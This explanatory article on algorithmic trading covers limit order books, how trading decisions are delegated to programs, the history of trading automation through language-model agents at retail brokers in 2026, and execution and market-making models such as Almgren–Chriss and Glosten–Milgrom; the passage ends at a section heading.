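# Algorithmic trading: what happens to markets when software agents decide the trades

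## What is algorithmic trading, and what is delegated?

Algorithmic trading is buying and selling shares, bonds, currencies and other financial assets through computer programs that decide at least the timing, price, size or venue of the orders. Each program acts for a person or firm, called the principal, which may be a pension fund with a million shares to sell, a bank, a hedge fund, or a trading firm with no outside clients. Some programs only carry out a person's decision to buy or sell, while others also make that decision.

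Algorithmic trading is decades old and now ordinary. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator to national supervisors, describes professional trading without algorithms as "an exception nowadays". Financial markets are also the oldest case of software making economic decisions for people and firms on a large scale, so they provide a long record of the results. Most of the vocabulary needed to understand that record comes from the limit order book.

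### A small order book

Many exchanges run a limit order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. Here is an invented example for a single stock.

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.04 | 700 |
| Sell | $20.03 | 400 |
| Sell | $20.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $20.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $19.99 | 500 |
| Buy | $19.98 | 800 |

The lowest price at which anyone will sell is $20.02, and the highest anyone will pay is $20.00. The two-cent gap is the spread. Depth is the number of shares waiting at or near the best prices. A buyer can get 200 shares at $20.02, and 1,300 in total before this sell side is empty.

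Now a buyer sends a market order for 500 shares, which is an instruction to buy at once at whatever prices the book offers. The order takes all 200 shares at $20.02 and 300 of the 400 at $20.03. The buyer pays $10,013, or $20.026 a share. Before the order, the midpoint between the two best prices was $20.01, a fair guess at what the share was worth, so buying immediately cost 1.6 cents a share. One cent of that is half the spread, and the other 0.6 of a cent is because the order was larger than the depth at the best price. The order has also moved the market, an effect traders call price impact. The best selling price is now $20.03, with 100 shares left there, and the midpoint is half a cent higher. The whole cost is a negligible $8 on 500 shares, but on 500,000 shares it can be the largest cost of the trade.

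A more patient buyer then sends a limit order for 400 shares at no more than $20.01. Nobody is selling at that price, so nothing trades. The order goes to the top of the buy side because $20.01 beats $20.00, and the spread, which the market order had widened to three cents, returns to two. If the buyer had offered $20.00 instead, the order would have stood in line behind the 300 shares already there, which is one reason traders care so much about arriving early. If the price rises and doesn't come back down, the patient buyer ends up with no shares.

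A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts quickly and cheaply without moving the price. Limit orders supply liquidity, and market orders use it up. Spread and depth are rough measures of liquidity, and either can be misleading on its own. A pension fund that needs to trade thousands of shares gains little from a one-cent spread if only ten shares are available at those prices.

Market makers are traders whose business is supplying limit orders on both sides of the book. A market maker who posted the $20.00 and $20.02 quotes, then bought 100 shares from an impatient seller and sold them to an impatient buyer, would earn $2. But some customers are better informed than the market maker. Suppose news breaks that makes the share worth $20.10, and a fast trader buys the 200 shares at $20.02 before the market maker can withdraw the offer. The market maker has lost $16, and has to buy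 and sell another 800 shares at a two-cent spread to earn it back.

That loss is called adverse selection. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces the idea to a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, in which a dealer sets both prices knowing that some customers are better informed, and the spread compensates the dealer for trading with them. Part of the spread therefore works like an insurance premium. Anything that makes market makers more vulnerable to these losses will tend to widen the spread, and ordinary investors pay for the increase.

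### Which decisions the program takes over

A trade involves at least six decisions: whether to trade at all, what to trade, how much, when, at what price and where. The choice of where to trade matters in the United States because 50.1% of share volume traded away from the exchanges in July 2026, according to *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a monthly briefing from the exchange operator Cboe.

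EU law has a slightly different list. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, trading is algorithmic if a program determines whether to start an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it after sending it. A system that only picks the venue doesn't count. Managing the order after sending it deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an offer that was sensible one second ago may now be mispriced, like the $20.02 offer in the example, and another trader can profit by accepting it.

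ESMA also settles two borderline cases. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count as algorithmic trading, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade. If a program chose the price or the quantity, the trading is algorithmic even when a human approves every order before it goes out. This also seems right as a description of delegation, because someone who clicks "approve" on several hundred orders an hour is not meaningfully setting their prices.

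Programs differ a good deal in how many of these decisions they take.

| Program | What people decide | What the program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | Whether to trade, what, the total amount, a deadline or a worst acceptable price | The size, timing and price of each piece, and usually the venue |
| Market-making program | Which assets to quote, how large a holding to risk | Both prices, the size on offer, when to change or withdraw a quote |
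| Arbitrage program | Which related assets to compare, how much money to risk | Whether a price gap is worth trading, and then when, how much, at what price and where |
| Fully automated fund | Which markets and data to use, how much risk to take | What to own and in what amounts, and the orders that follow from this |
| Learning agent | The aim, the permitted actions, the limits | Any of the decisions above, and the strategy for making them |

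The execution algorithm has the narrowest job. A fund manager makes the entire investment decision, such as to sell 500,000 shares today. The program then splits the order into small pieces so that they don't use up the best-priced orders in the book and fill at worse prices, as the 500-share order did.

In market making and arbitrage, no person decides on individual trades. A market-making program keeps a buy quote and a sell quote in the order book and adjusts them as conditions change, for instance lowering both when the firm holds too many shares. *Algorithmic Trading* (2026), by the consultancy iason, describes the aim of arbitrage as profiting from temporary mispricings between related instruments. The program buys the underpriced instrument and sells the overpriced one, and the firm gains if the gap closes, whichever way the market as a whole moves. People chose the pair of instruments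 and the amount at stake, probably weeks earlier.

In a fully automated fund, the program also picks the investments. Researchers build the model, managers decide how much risk it takes, and neither group intervenes after that. It is hard to know how many funds work this way. A fund whose manager overrules the model twice a year is still mostly automated, but those two decisions may be the most important of the year.

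Strictly speaking, the learning agent doesn't belong in a row of its own, since it could do any of the other jobs. It differs from the other agents in who worked out the strategy. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the economist Itay Goldstein contrasts older algorithms, which follow the instructions of the people who deploy them, with newer ones that find their own strategies by trying actions and updating a record of what paid off. The newer algorithms may find strategies that the people behind them would never have thought of. Nobody outside the firms can say how common this is in live markets. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders rely on which algorithms, so his own work on the subject uses simulated markets.

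### The principal and the program

Economists call an arrangement like this a principal–agent relation. The agent acts for the principal, who cannot observe or check everything the agent does. The principal states an aim and some limits and leaves the rest to the agent.

The usual worry in that literature is the agent's motive. A broker who earns a commission on every trade, for example, has a reason to trade too much. A program has no financial or personal interests of its own, but its maker might. Execution algorithms often belong to brokers, who offer clients a menu of them, so a pension fund may delegate to a fund manager, who delegates to a broker, who delegates to a program that an outside vendor wrote. The problem of motive remains among the people and firms further up this chain. Who is legally responsible for the result is a separate question.

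A client might tell a human broker to sell 50,000 shares today, carefully. The broker knows from experience what clients mean by "carefully". If the client says 500,000 by mistake, and has never sold more than 50,000, a good broker calls back to check. If the price falls 8% in two minutes, the broker stops and asks. A program does these things only if somebody anticipated them and wrote them into the code. But it handles the thousandth order exactly as it handled the first, can follow many venues at once, and leaves a precise record, so the human isn't obviously the better agent, at least for routine orders.

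*On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026) reports that most share trading in India a decade ago involved calling a dealer at a brokerage. Dealer-led systems have since fallen from more than 60% of turnover in shares to about 25%, but algorithms account for only part of that change. *Market Pulse* (Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), by economists at India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), breaks down the exchange's turnover by channel. Between the financial year to March 2015 and April–June 2026, brokers' terminals lost about 42 percentage points of turnover in shares. Colocated servers, which are traders' machines inside the exchange's own data centre, gained 21 points, and phone apps gained 22. The apps' gain is about half the size of the terminals' loss, and people who place orders by tapping a screen delegate only the delivery of the order.

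The program differs from the broker most in speed. A person takes around a quarter of a second to react, and in that time a program that sends one order every millisecond has sent 250. The principal therefore cannot watch each order and step in, and has to do most of the supervising beforehand, through tests and limits. While the program runs, the principal can supervise only crudely, with an alarm and an off switch.

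This means mistakes can occur in four places. One is the aim. A manager might order the program to finish selling by four o'clock, and it does so at terrible prices, when the manager would have happily waited until morning. Another is the code, where a misplaced minus sign can turn selling into buying. ESMA warns that problems can also develop gradually, as small recalibrations add up to a materially different program that nobody has tested.

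The limits can also be wrong. A cap of 10,000 shares per order is cautious for a $20 share, since it limits the order to $200,000, but reckless for a $2,000 share, since it allows an order of $20 million. Such a cap is an automatic check that blocks an order before it reaches the market. In 2024, following a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and the national supervisors reviewed these checks and found that most firms had built them in, but that practice often varied and was not always robust. Finally, supervision can fail. When the alarm goes off, the one person with authority to stop the program may be at lunch, or may assume it is a false alarm because the previous nine were.

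A large loss often requires two of these failures at once, because a tight limit or an alert supervisor can contain a coding mistake that would otherwise be ruinous. This is somewhat reassuring when a person wrote the program's rules. But no one writes a learning agent's strategy, so a reviewer can't check it line by line against what the principal intended. Protection then depends more on stating the aim well and on setting limits that hold whatever the agent does.

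### How much trading is algorithmic?

Electronic trading, which is often confused with algorithmic trading, means only that computers transmit and match orders. Someone who chooses the share, the quantity and the price, then taps "buy" on a phone, is trading electronically but not algorithmically.

High-frequency trading (HFT) is a type of algorithmic trading in which a firm trades for its own account, relies on very fast reactions and holds positions briefly. This excludes the pension fund's execution algorithm, which works through its order over a whole day. The boundaries of HFT are still vague. In *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), the Congressional Research Service told the US Congress that the term had no "precise legal or regulatory definition".

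The best recent figure for algorithmic trading as a whole comes from the NSE, a fully electronic exchange. Patnaik and colleagues found that algorithms accounted for 57% of turnover in shares in April–June 2026, up from 39% in the year to March 2015. Colocated servers carried 43% of turnover in the same quarter, so algorithmic orders sent by other routes made up at least 14% of turnover. In futures on shares and share indices, the algorithmic share was 70%. These figures describe one exchange with a very large options business, and there is no good reason to assume they apply to New York or Frankfurt.

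Even within the NSE, the algorithmic share of trading depends on how turnover is measured. Algorithms accounted for 60% of options turnover measured by premium, the price buyers pay for the contracts. They accounted for 66% of turnover in all equity derivatives, measured by the value of the underlying shares. Futures make up less than 1% of that second total, so the six-point gap comes almost entirely from the difference in measurement.

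In Europe the unit of measurement matters far more. In an ESMA study of 100 stocks in nine countries, HFT accounted for around 60% of orders but only 22% of the value traded, according to WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*. Fast traders cancel a great many orders before they are filled. Estimates also depend on whether a researcher counts firms whose main business is HFT or orders that behave like HFT, whoever sent them. For May 2013, ESMA's estimates ranged from 24% to 43% of value traded depending on the method, according to the law firm notice CMS's *ESMA* (2014). Estimates can also differ because every trade has two sides. If programs do half of all the buying and half of all the selling, and meet their counterparties at random, an author can accurately report their share as 50% of the total buying and selling or as 75% of trades, counting every trade with a program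 on at least one side.

The United States has no figure of the same quality. In 2020, staff of the securities regulator, the SEC, described the use of algorithms only as "pervasive". The numbers in circulation need to be read with care. *Beyond the Data*, an article in the trade magazine The TRADE, repeats estimates of 60–73% for US shares, 40–50% for European shares and more than 70% for futures, and attributes them loosely to a 2022 survey and two companies. The US range is identical to one that circulated in 2009 for the share of high-frequency firms alone.

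## How did programs take over trading?

Programs took over trading one job at a time, over about fifty years. Aldridge describes three waves: electronic order books replaced the trading floor, high-frequency firms began competing on speed, and agents built on language models are now starting to act for people. This outline is sound but understates the role of market rules, which mattered at least as much as computers because they often determined whether replacing a person was profitable.

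### Carrying the order, 1971–1987

In 1970 several people handled a small order on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). A broker phoned or wired it to a clerk at the edge of the trading floor, and a floor broker carried it to the post where that share traded. A specialist, the dealer in charge of the share, then matched it with another order or took the other side of the trade. Shares in many smaller companies traded off the exchange, and a broker who wanted the best price for them had to phone several dealers.

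Nasdaq opened in February 1971 as a network of screens showing dealers' prices. Brokers no longer had to phone around to compare prices, although they still had to phone a dealer to trade. In 1976 the NYSE introduced DOT (Designated Order Turnaround), which sent small orders straight to the specialist's post, replacing the floor brokers who had carried them. Neither system made trading decisions. US brokers had a new reason to cut the cost of handling orders, because fixed commissions had ended in May 1975 and clients could now shop around.

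Once orders could arrive as data, a computer could produce them, even five hundred at once. This became valuable in April 1982, when futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, began trading in Chicago. The price of these contracts should stay close to the cost of the shares, and arbitrage traders could profit whenever a gap opened. The gap would probably have closed before clerks could buy shares in all 500 companies by hand, but a computer could send the whole list through DOT almost immediately.

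Wall Street called this program trading. The NYSE defined it as any order for shares of at least 15 companies worth $1 million or more in total. A "program" was therefore a list of trades, and people usually still decided when to send it. Funds that used portfolio insurance delegated more of the decision to a formula, which set how many futures to sell as prices fell. These funds were among the heavy sellers in the crash of October 1987.

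### Dealers lose their monopoly, 1988–1999

During the 1987 crash, many Nasdaq dealers stopped answering their phones. In 1988 Nasdaq therefore required them to take part in its Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled small orders at a dealer's displayed price. Dealers could no longer refuse these trades, but they still typed in their prices by hand. Day traders learned to look for dealers who were slow to react to news and to trade at the old price before it changed. Faster software helped these traders make money at the dealers' expense. Datek, a brokerage that served such traders, backed the programmer Joshua Levine, who launched a trading system called Island in 1996.

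Island was an electronic communication network (ECN), a computer system that used a limit order book to match customers' orders without a dealer. An older network, Instinet, had long offered large investors a similar service. Prices on these networks were often missing from the public quotes, so a dealer could offer institutions a better price on Instinet than the one the public saw on Nasdaq.

The rules changed after a scandal over Nasdaq dealers' quotes. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares had almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar during 1991, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. From January 1997 the SEC's Order Handling Rules required dealers to display customers' limit orders that beat their own prices, and brought the prices dealers posted on electronic communication networks (ECNs)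 into the public quotes. In December 1998 the SEC adopted Regulation ATS, which let ECNs operate as brokers without registering as exchanges.

Almost anyone's limit order could now compete with a dealer's. A trading firm could post orders on both sides of an ECN's book and earn the spread without being an official Nasdaq dealer. Island also paid the firm a small rebate whenever one of its standing orders traded. Getco and Tradebot, which became large high-frequency trading firms, were both founded in 1999. In futures, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had launched its electronic platform, Globex, in 1992, and trading gradually moved from the pits to screens.

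### One-cent prices, 2001

US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar until 1997 and then mostly in sixteenths. By April 2001 both the NYSE and Nasdaq had switched to cents. A market maker who bought and sold 1,000 shares earned $62.50 at a spread of one sixteenth, but only $10 at a spread of one cent. A dealer watching a handful of companies couldn't trade enough shares to make up the difference, but a program quoting hundreds of companies could.

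Smaller price steps also spread standing orders over more prices, which left fewer shares at the best one. A fund with 500,000 shares to sell had to split the order into more, smaller pieces. Traders at brokerages had done this by hand, but execution algorithms took over much of their work. In 2003 the NYSE began updating its quotes automatically, which gave these programs more current prices.

### Could a program outtrade a person?

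In 2001, the same year as the switch to cents, Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM published *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, which described the first laboratory markets in which programs and people traded against each other. A continuous double auction, the mechanism behind most limit order books, lets buyers and sellers post an offer or accept someone else's at any moment.

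Each trader received private limit prices. A buyer with a limit of $2.00 who paid $1.80 earned 20 cents, and a seller earned any amount received above the limit. According to De Luca, Szostek and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, the IBM team ran six experiments. Each had equal numbers of people and agents, and all its agents used the same strategy.

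The agents used simple strategies. In two experiments they used Zero-Intelligence-Plus (ZIP), which adds a profit margin to the limit price and adjusts the margin in response to market activity. In the other four they used a modified version of a method by Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut, which estimates from recent orders how likely each possible price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected profit.

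The IBM team slowed the agents so that people would have a chance to trade with them. "Fast" agents slept for about a second at a time but woke early whenever anyone posted an offer or traded. "Slow" agents, which the team used in only one experiment, slept for about five seconds and woke early only for trades.

The agents won all six times. Their average profit was 10,381 units, 41% more than the people's 7,358. A fairer comparison divides each group's profit by what it would have earned had every trade taken place at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. On that measure the agents scored 102.6% and the people 87.6%. A group can score above 100% by buying below the equilibrium price or selling above it, at the expense of those it trades with. Reaction speed probably wasn't the agents' only advantage, because they won the slow experiment too, although one experiment is weak evidence.

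Prices also stayed far from equilibrium when people and agents traded together in the laboratory. Das and colleagues hadn't expected this, because markets made up only of people, or only of agents, had reliably settled close to it.

Nobody replicated the experiment for ten years. De Luca and Cliff, in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*, then ran four sessions, each with six people and six agents, and the agents earned about 22% more on average. The gap depended heavily on the agents' strategy. ZIP agents beat the people by 5% and 11%, while agents using GDX, a newer descendant of the Gjerstad–Dickhaut method, beat them by 36% and 35%. None of the people had traded electronically for a living, so the result is weak evidence about how agents would do against professionals. In later experiments at Wuhan University, fast ZIP buyers earned more than human buyers,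 but fast ZIP sellers earned less than human sellers.

The IBM paper predicted that machine superiority could have an impact "measured in billions of dollars annually", and newspapers around the world covered it. The paper probably wasn't a major cause of automation, since firms already had good financial reasons to automate. It mattered because it showed that a few simple rules could be enough to beat a person. ZIP needs very little computation, and De Luca, Szostek and colleagues say this later interested firms competing on speed.

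### Rules that made venues compete, 2005–2007

The NYSE specialist survived all of this. An older US rule discouraged other venues from trading at a worse price than the floor's, even though a person might take many seconds to honour that price. When the floor had the better price, a fast venue had to send the order there and wait.

Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005 and which took full effect in 2007, protected only quotes that a computer could trade against immediately. The NYSE had to automate or lose that protection for its quotes. It automated, but by the SEC's count its share of trading in its own listed companies still fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009. Over the same period, its average time to fill a small order that could trade immediately fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7.

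In Europe, the first MiFID directive took effect in November 2007. It stopped countries from requiring that shares be traded on the home exchange. Chi-X, a new venue based in London, had opened that March and soon competed for trading in the shares of Europe's largest companies.

With the same share trading on several venues at once, a person could no longer keep up with the prices. Brokers needed programs to find the best price, and market makers had to change their quotes on every venue as soon as the price moved on one. A firm that reacted faster than its rivals could also profit from their outdated quotes. New venues needed someone to post prices before they had customers, and high-frequency firms were willing to do it.

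According to Aldridge, these firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s. The study Aldridge cites, by the economist Albert Menkveld, followed a single large trading firm in Dutch shares in 2007 and 2008, which is far too little evidence for a claim about most venues. There is little doubt, though, that such firms were taking over more of the market making.

The rules seem to have affected when programs took over trading more than whether they eventually did. Nasdaq had screens for 25 years before its dealers lost their privileged position, which suggests that technology alone wasn't enough. But Island and Instinet existed before the rules that admitted them, and regulators could hardly have protected automatic quotes if nobody had been offering them.

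### From written rules to learned ones

By 2010 programs did most of the quoting and order-splitting in shares of large US companies, but people still wrote their rules. Machine learning began to take over part of the rule-writing. Its use in forecasting has no clear starting date, because quantitative funds had been fitting statistical models to past prices since the 1980s.

The milestones in trade execution are clearer, though most are company announcements. JPMorgan disclosed in 2017 that it was using a learning program called LOXM to execute trades in European shares. In 2020 the Canadian bank RBC launched Aiden, which uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Neither announcement shows how much trading these programs handle or how much money they save clients.

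Exchanges have also used machine learning. Nasdaq (2023) announced in September that the SEC had approved what Nasdaq called the first AI-powered order type at an exchange, the Dynamic Midpoint Extended Life Order. The existing version, designed for investors with longer horizons, made both sides wait ten milliseconds before they could trade at the midpoint of the spread. Waiting gives some protection against faster traders, but an investor who waits too long may miss a trade. The new version uses reinforcement learning to vary the wait with market conditions. The investor still decides what to buy, but software now sets the wait, which people at the exchange had previously fixed at a single number.

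The published performance figures come from simulations. Markets Media's *Nasdaq Files for Its First AI-Based Order Type* quotes a 20.3% rise in the rate at which orders were filled and an 11.4% fall in "mark-outs", which measure how far the price moves against a trader just after a trade. It also quotes a combined improvement of 31.7%, but this is the sum of the other two figures and isn't a meaningful measure. *Nasdaq to Roll Out its First AI-Powered Order Type* (Basar, 2023) reported in October 2023 that the exchange planned to introduce the order type over the next few months. There is good documentation of the regulatory approval but not of any benefit to investors in live trading.

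### Agents for ordinary investors, 2025–2026

The newest programs decide what to trade and enter the order, work that most private investors had still done themselves. A language model can turn a plain English request into an order if a broker gives it access. Most brokers that do so use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In two early connections from 2025, the Indian broker Zerodha let assistants read a customer's account but not trade, while Alpaca, a US broker popular with programmers, let them place orders.

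Larger consumer platforms followed in 2026. Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, opened an MCP connection for technically minded users in May. In June, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a service that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade within limits the user sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to AI assistants.

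At the end of September, Robinhood put agents inside its own app, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer could ask for $200 of Ford shares, or set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades if certain conditions hold. The agent has its own account, and the customer can cap the size of its trades. Customers don't have to approve each trade, so an agent can place orders without anyone looking at them first.

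Not all of the 29 million people with access will necessarily use it. Robinhood told Roberts that more than 150,000 customers, about 0.5% of the total, had opened agent accounts through the earlier MCP connection. On its earnings call in late October, the company said agent accounts held more than $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on its platform, or about 0.06%, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The average is no more than about $1,700 per account, if the number of accounts hasn't fallen and the total is close to $250 million. Many of these customers may just be experimenting.

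Robinhood says that agents are "transacting" on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 transactions per account every day, which is hard to believe if each one is a trade. The count may include requests for prices and account data, but Robinhood hasn't defined it, so the figure can't be used to measure trading.

Charles Schwab, which holds $13.33 trillion of client assets, has moved more cautiously. In October 2026 it outlined a limited pilot that began with a single AI model. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that the model cannot move money out of client accounts, and that Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as a client. The article doesn't make clear whether the model may still place orders.

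By late 2026, private investors at several brokers could let a language model place orders, but at Robinhood, the one large broker with published figures, very little money was involved. Professional investors had delegated far more to programs, though mostly to conventional algorithms and specialised learning systems. No public count exists of the orders that language-model agents place for funds or banks. A model that takes a second or more to answer is far too slow to compete with high-frequency firms in quoting prices, so professionals are more likely to use it for research, slower investment decisions, or writing the code of faster programs.

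## How does a trading algorithm decide?

Most trading programs decide on an order with a short calculation from a few numbers, such as the current price, the number of shares left to sell and how much the price has been moving. People wrote the standard formulas for execution, market making and arbitrage, and anyone can check them with a calculator, but a strategy that a program has learned is much harder to check.

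### Selling by the clock or by volume

Suppose a fund has 100,000 shares to sell in four hours. The simplest execution algorithm sells 25,000 an hour in small, evenly spaced orders. Traders call this TWAP, for time-weighted average price. But it sells just as fast when few people are trading, which is when its orders move the price most.

A VWAP algorithm (volume-weighted average price) follows the market's usual daily pattern instead. If past data show that 35% of the trading in those four hours happens in the first hour, 15% in each of the next two and 35% in the last, the program sells 35,000 shares, then 15,000, 15,000 and 35,000. The name comes from a benchmark, probably the best-known one in trading according to Middleton, in *Algorithmic strategies explained*:

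VWAP = total value of all trades ÷ total number of shares traded

If 1,000 shares trade at $20.00 and 3,000 at $19.80, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is $19.85. A program that trades in proportion to market volume will get an average price close to the VWAP, but that isn't necessarily a good price. If the share price falls 5% during the sale, the VWAP falls too, and the program can match it exactly while the fund loses money.

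Participation algorithms trade a fixed percentage of the market's actual volume. An algorithm set to 10% sells one share for every nine that other people trade. If total volume comes to only 600,000 shares, a fund with 100,000 to sell still has 40,000 left at the end. The algorithm also sells faster whenever others trade more, even if they are panicking. A large seller of US stock index futures was using such a program on 6 May 2010, the day of the best-known flash crash.

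BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a central bankers' study of currency trading, calls the underlying problem an "execution trilemma". A trader wants little price impact, little exposure to price moves while waiting, and certainty that the order will be completed, but improving one usually worsens another. The participation algorithm limits price impact but doesn't guarantee that the order will be completed. TWAP and VWAP are more likely to finish on time, but may trade at poor prices to do so.

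These simple schedules remain popular. The TRADE's *The 2026 Algorithmic Trading Survey* (2026) found that 82% of responding asset managers used VWAP algorithms, 70% used participation algorithms and 43% used TWAP. The respondents were traditional investors who don't bet on falling prices, and 78% were in Europe, including the UK. The percentages don't show how much money each type of algorithm trades.

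### The price of waiting

None of these schedules accounts for how far the price might fall while the fund waits. Selling fast pushes the price down, but selling slowly leaves the fund holding shares that may lose value for unrelated reasons. In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, Almgren and Chriss (1999) turned this trade-off into a formula. According to *Optimal basket liquidation with finite time horizon for CARA investors*, many execution algorithms that practitioners run are based on a later version of their model.

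Almgren and Chriss divide price impact into two parts. Permanent impact lasts at least until the sale is over. If it is proportional to the number of shares sold, it costs practically the same on every schedule, so the program can ignore it when choosing one. Temporary impact lasts only while the fund is selling, and it grows with the speed of selling. If selling v shares an hour lowers the price by η·v, the fund loses that amount on each of the v shares, or η·v² an hour. Selling everything in half the time quadruples the hourly loss, so the total cost of temporary impact doubles.

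The risk of waiting depends on the number of shares still unsold, x, and on the volatility σ, which measures how much the price typically moves. Almgren and Chriss measure risk as the variance of the proceeds, which builds up at a rate of σ²·x² an hour. The principal then has to supply a number for risk aversion, λ, which sets how many dollars of expected cost are worth paying to remove one unit of variance. The program looks for the schedule with the smallest total, over the whole sale, of

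η·v² + λ·σ²·x²

The solution is

x(t) = X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ = √(λσ²/η)

Here X is the number of shares at the start, T is the time allowed, and x(t) is the number left at time t. The function sinh(z) is short for (e^z − e^−z)/2. It is almost equal to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. Everything about the trade-off is in κ, which sets how steeply the holding declines. High volatility or strong risk aversion raises κ, and the program sells more at the beginning. High temporary impact lowers κ and spreads the sale out. (The formula for κ is exact if the program trades continuously and a good approximation if it trades at short intervals.)

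When κT is close to 0, the path is nearly a straight line, and about half the shares remain halfway through the trading period. When κT is 2, the fraction remaining at that point is sinh(1)/sinh(2) = 1.175/3.627, or about 32%.

To put dollars on this, suppose the 100,000 shares cost $20 each, the price typically moves 40 cents in a 6.5-hour trading day, and selling 25,000 shares an hour lowers the price by 2 cents. The formula then gives these results for a four-hour sale:

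| κT | Left after 1 hour | Left after 2 hours | Left after 3 hours | Cost of temporary impact | Standard deviation of proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 75,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | $2,000 | $18,120 |
| 1 | 70,000 | 44,300 | 21,500 | $2,037 | $17,030 |
| 2 | 58,700 | 32,400 | 14,400 | $2,379 | $14,760 |

The risk in this example is much larger than the impact cost. With the even schedule, the fund expects to lose $2,000 to temporary impact, but on about one day in three its proceeds will be more than $18,120 above or below what it expected. Moving from the even schedule to κT = 1 costs $37 and reduces the standard deviation by $1,090. Moving from there to κT = 2 costs another $342 and reduces it by another $2,270, so each further dollar of impact reduces risk by less. Almgren and Chriss show that a small first step away from the even schedule is always worth the cost, unless the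 principal doesn't care about risk at all.

Their test case was selling a million shares of a $50 stock with 30% annual volatility within five days. κ was about 0.6 a day, so κT was about 3 and only 21% of the shares would be unsold halfway through.

This program makes no decisions once the sale has begun. Almgren and Chriss assume that past price moves don't help to predict future ones, so the program has no reason to change its plan along the way and can calculate the entire schedule before sending its first order. They also estimated how much a program could gain by reacting to short-term patterns in prices. In their examples, the gain ranged from $19 to $2,571 a day however large the order was, which is very little for an institution selling millions of dollars' worth of shares.

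The order size X doesn't appear in κ, so the formula gives the same selling curve for 10 million shares as for 100,000. No sensible trader would sell both the same way. The curves match because the model makes temporary impact exactly proportional to trading speed. *Optimal execution with nonlinear cost functions and trading-enhanced risk* extends the model to other relationships, including the popular assumption that impact grows with the square root of speed.

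Choosing λ is the harder practical problem, because few fund managers could say how many dollars they would pay to remove one squared dollar of variance. A program can instead offer settings such as low, medium and high urgency and convert each into a value of λ, but then whoever chose those values has made part of the client's decision.

### From the schedule to the orders

A schedule only gives the program a target for the next few minutes. The program still has to choose between selling at once to the highest bidder and posting a limit order that might not fill. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) studied these choices using one broker's records of four standard execution algorithms in US shares between 2012 and 2016. The average client order was for $287,000 of shares and ran for 84 minutes. The algorithms split the 2.3 million client orders into more than 300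 million smaller ones, an average of more than 130 each.

More than 80% of the small orders were limit orders, and fewer than 0.4% were market orders. The programs alternated between waiting for someone to accept their price and accepting someone else's. They waited to avoid paying the spread, then traded more aggressively when they needed to catch up.

Waiting also cost money. Ten seconds after a program posted a patient limit order, the quotes had moved by an average of 0.84 basis points, or 0.0084% of the price, compared with 2.03 basis points after an aggressive order. Other traders apparently reacted to the patient order even if it never traded. Almgren and Chriss's formula leaves this cost out because it counts only the cost of shares the fund sells. The cost per order is small, but the program sends many orders.

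### Quoting to customers who may know more

Because of adverse selection, even a market maker with no expenses and no profit needs a gap between its buying and selling prices. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed how to calculate that gap in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*. They credit the basic idea to a 1971 article.

Suppose a share is worth either $99 or $101, with equal odds. One customer in five knows the true value and buys if it is $101 or sells if it is $99. The other customers buy or sell at random. The market maker can't tell which customers are informed.

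If the value is $101, then out of 100 customers the 20 informed ones buy, and so do 40 of the other 80, which makes 60 buyers. If the value is $99, there are only 40 buyers. A purchase is therefore evidence that the share is worth more, and it moves the odds of $101 from 50% to 60%. The market maker should charge what the share is worth on average given that someone wants to buy it:

Selling price = 0.6 × $101 + 0.4 × $99 = $100.20

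The same reasoning for a customer who wants to sell gives a buying price of $99.80. At these quotes the market maker breaks even. If the share turns out to be worth $101, the market maker loses $48 by selling 60 shares at $100.20 and gains $48 by buying 40 at $99.80. The uninformed customers pay 20 cents a trade on average, all of which goes to the informed ones.

After each trade, the program updates its odds and recalculates its quotes. If the first customer buys, the odds of $101 rise to 60%, and the new quotes are $100.00 and $100.38. If the next customer sells, the odds return to 50% and the quotes return to their starting values. A long run of buyers would push both quotes towards $101, even without any announcement.

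The spread widens as the proportion of informed customers rises. If 40% of them knew the value, the first quotes would be $99.60 and $100.40, twice as far apart. In reality, a wide spread also drives away uninformed customers, which raises the proportion of informed ones and widens the spread further. Glosten and Milgrom show that the market can shut down. In an example where the share is worth either $1 or $11, the market maker may be unable to break even at any selling price once 30% of traders are informed.

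A real program has to estimate the proportion of informed customers, for instance by checking how far the price moves against it in the seconds after each trade. Its estimate will wrongly include some customers who merely react faster to public news.

### Adjusting for inventory

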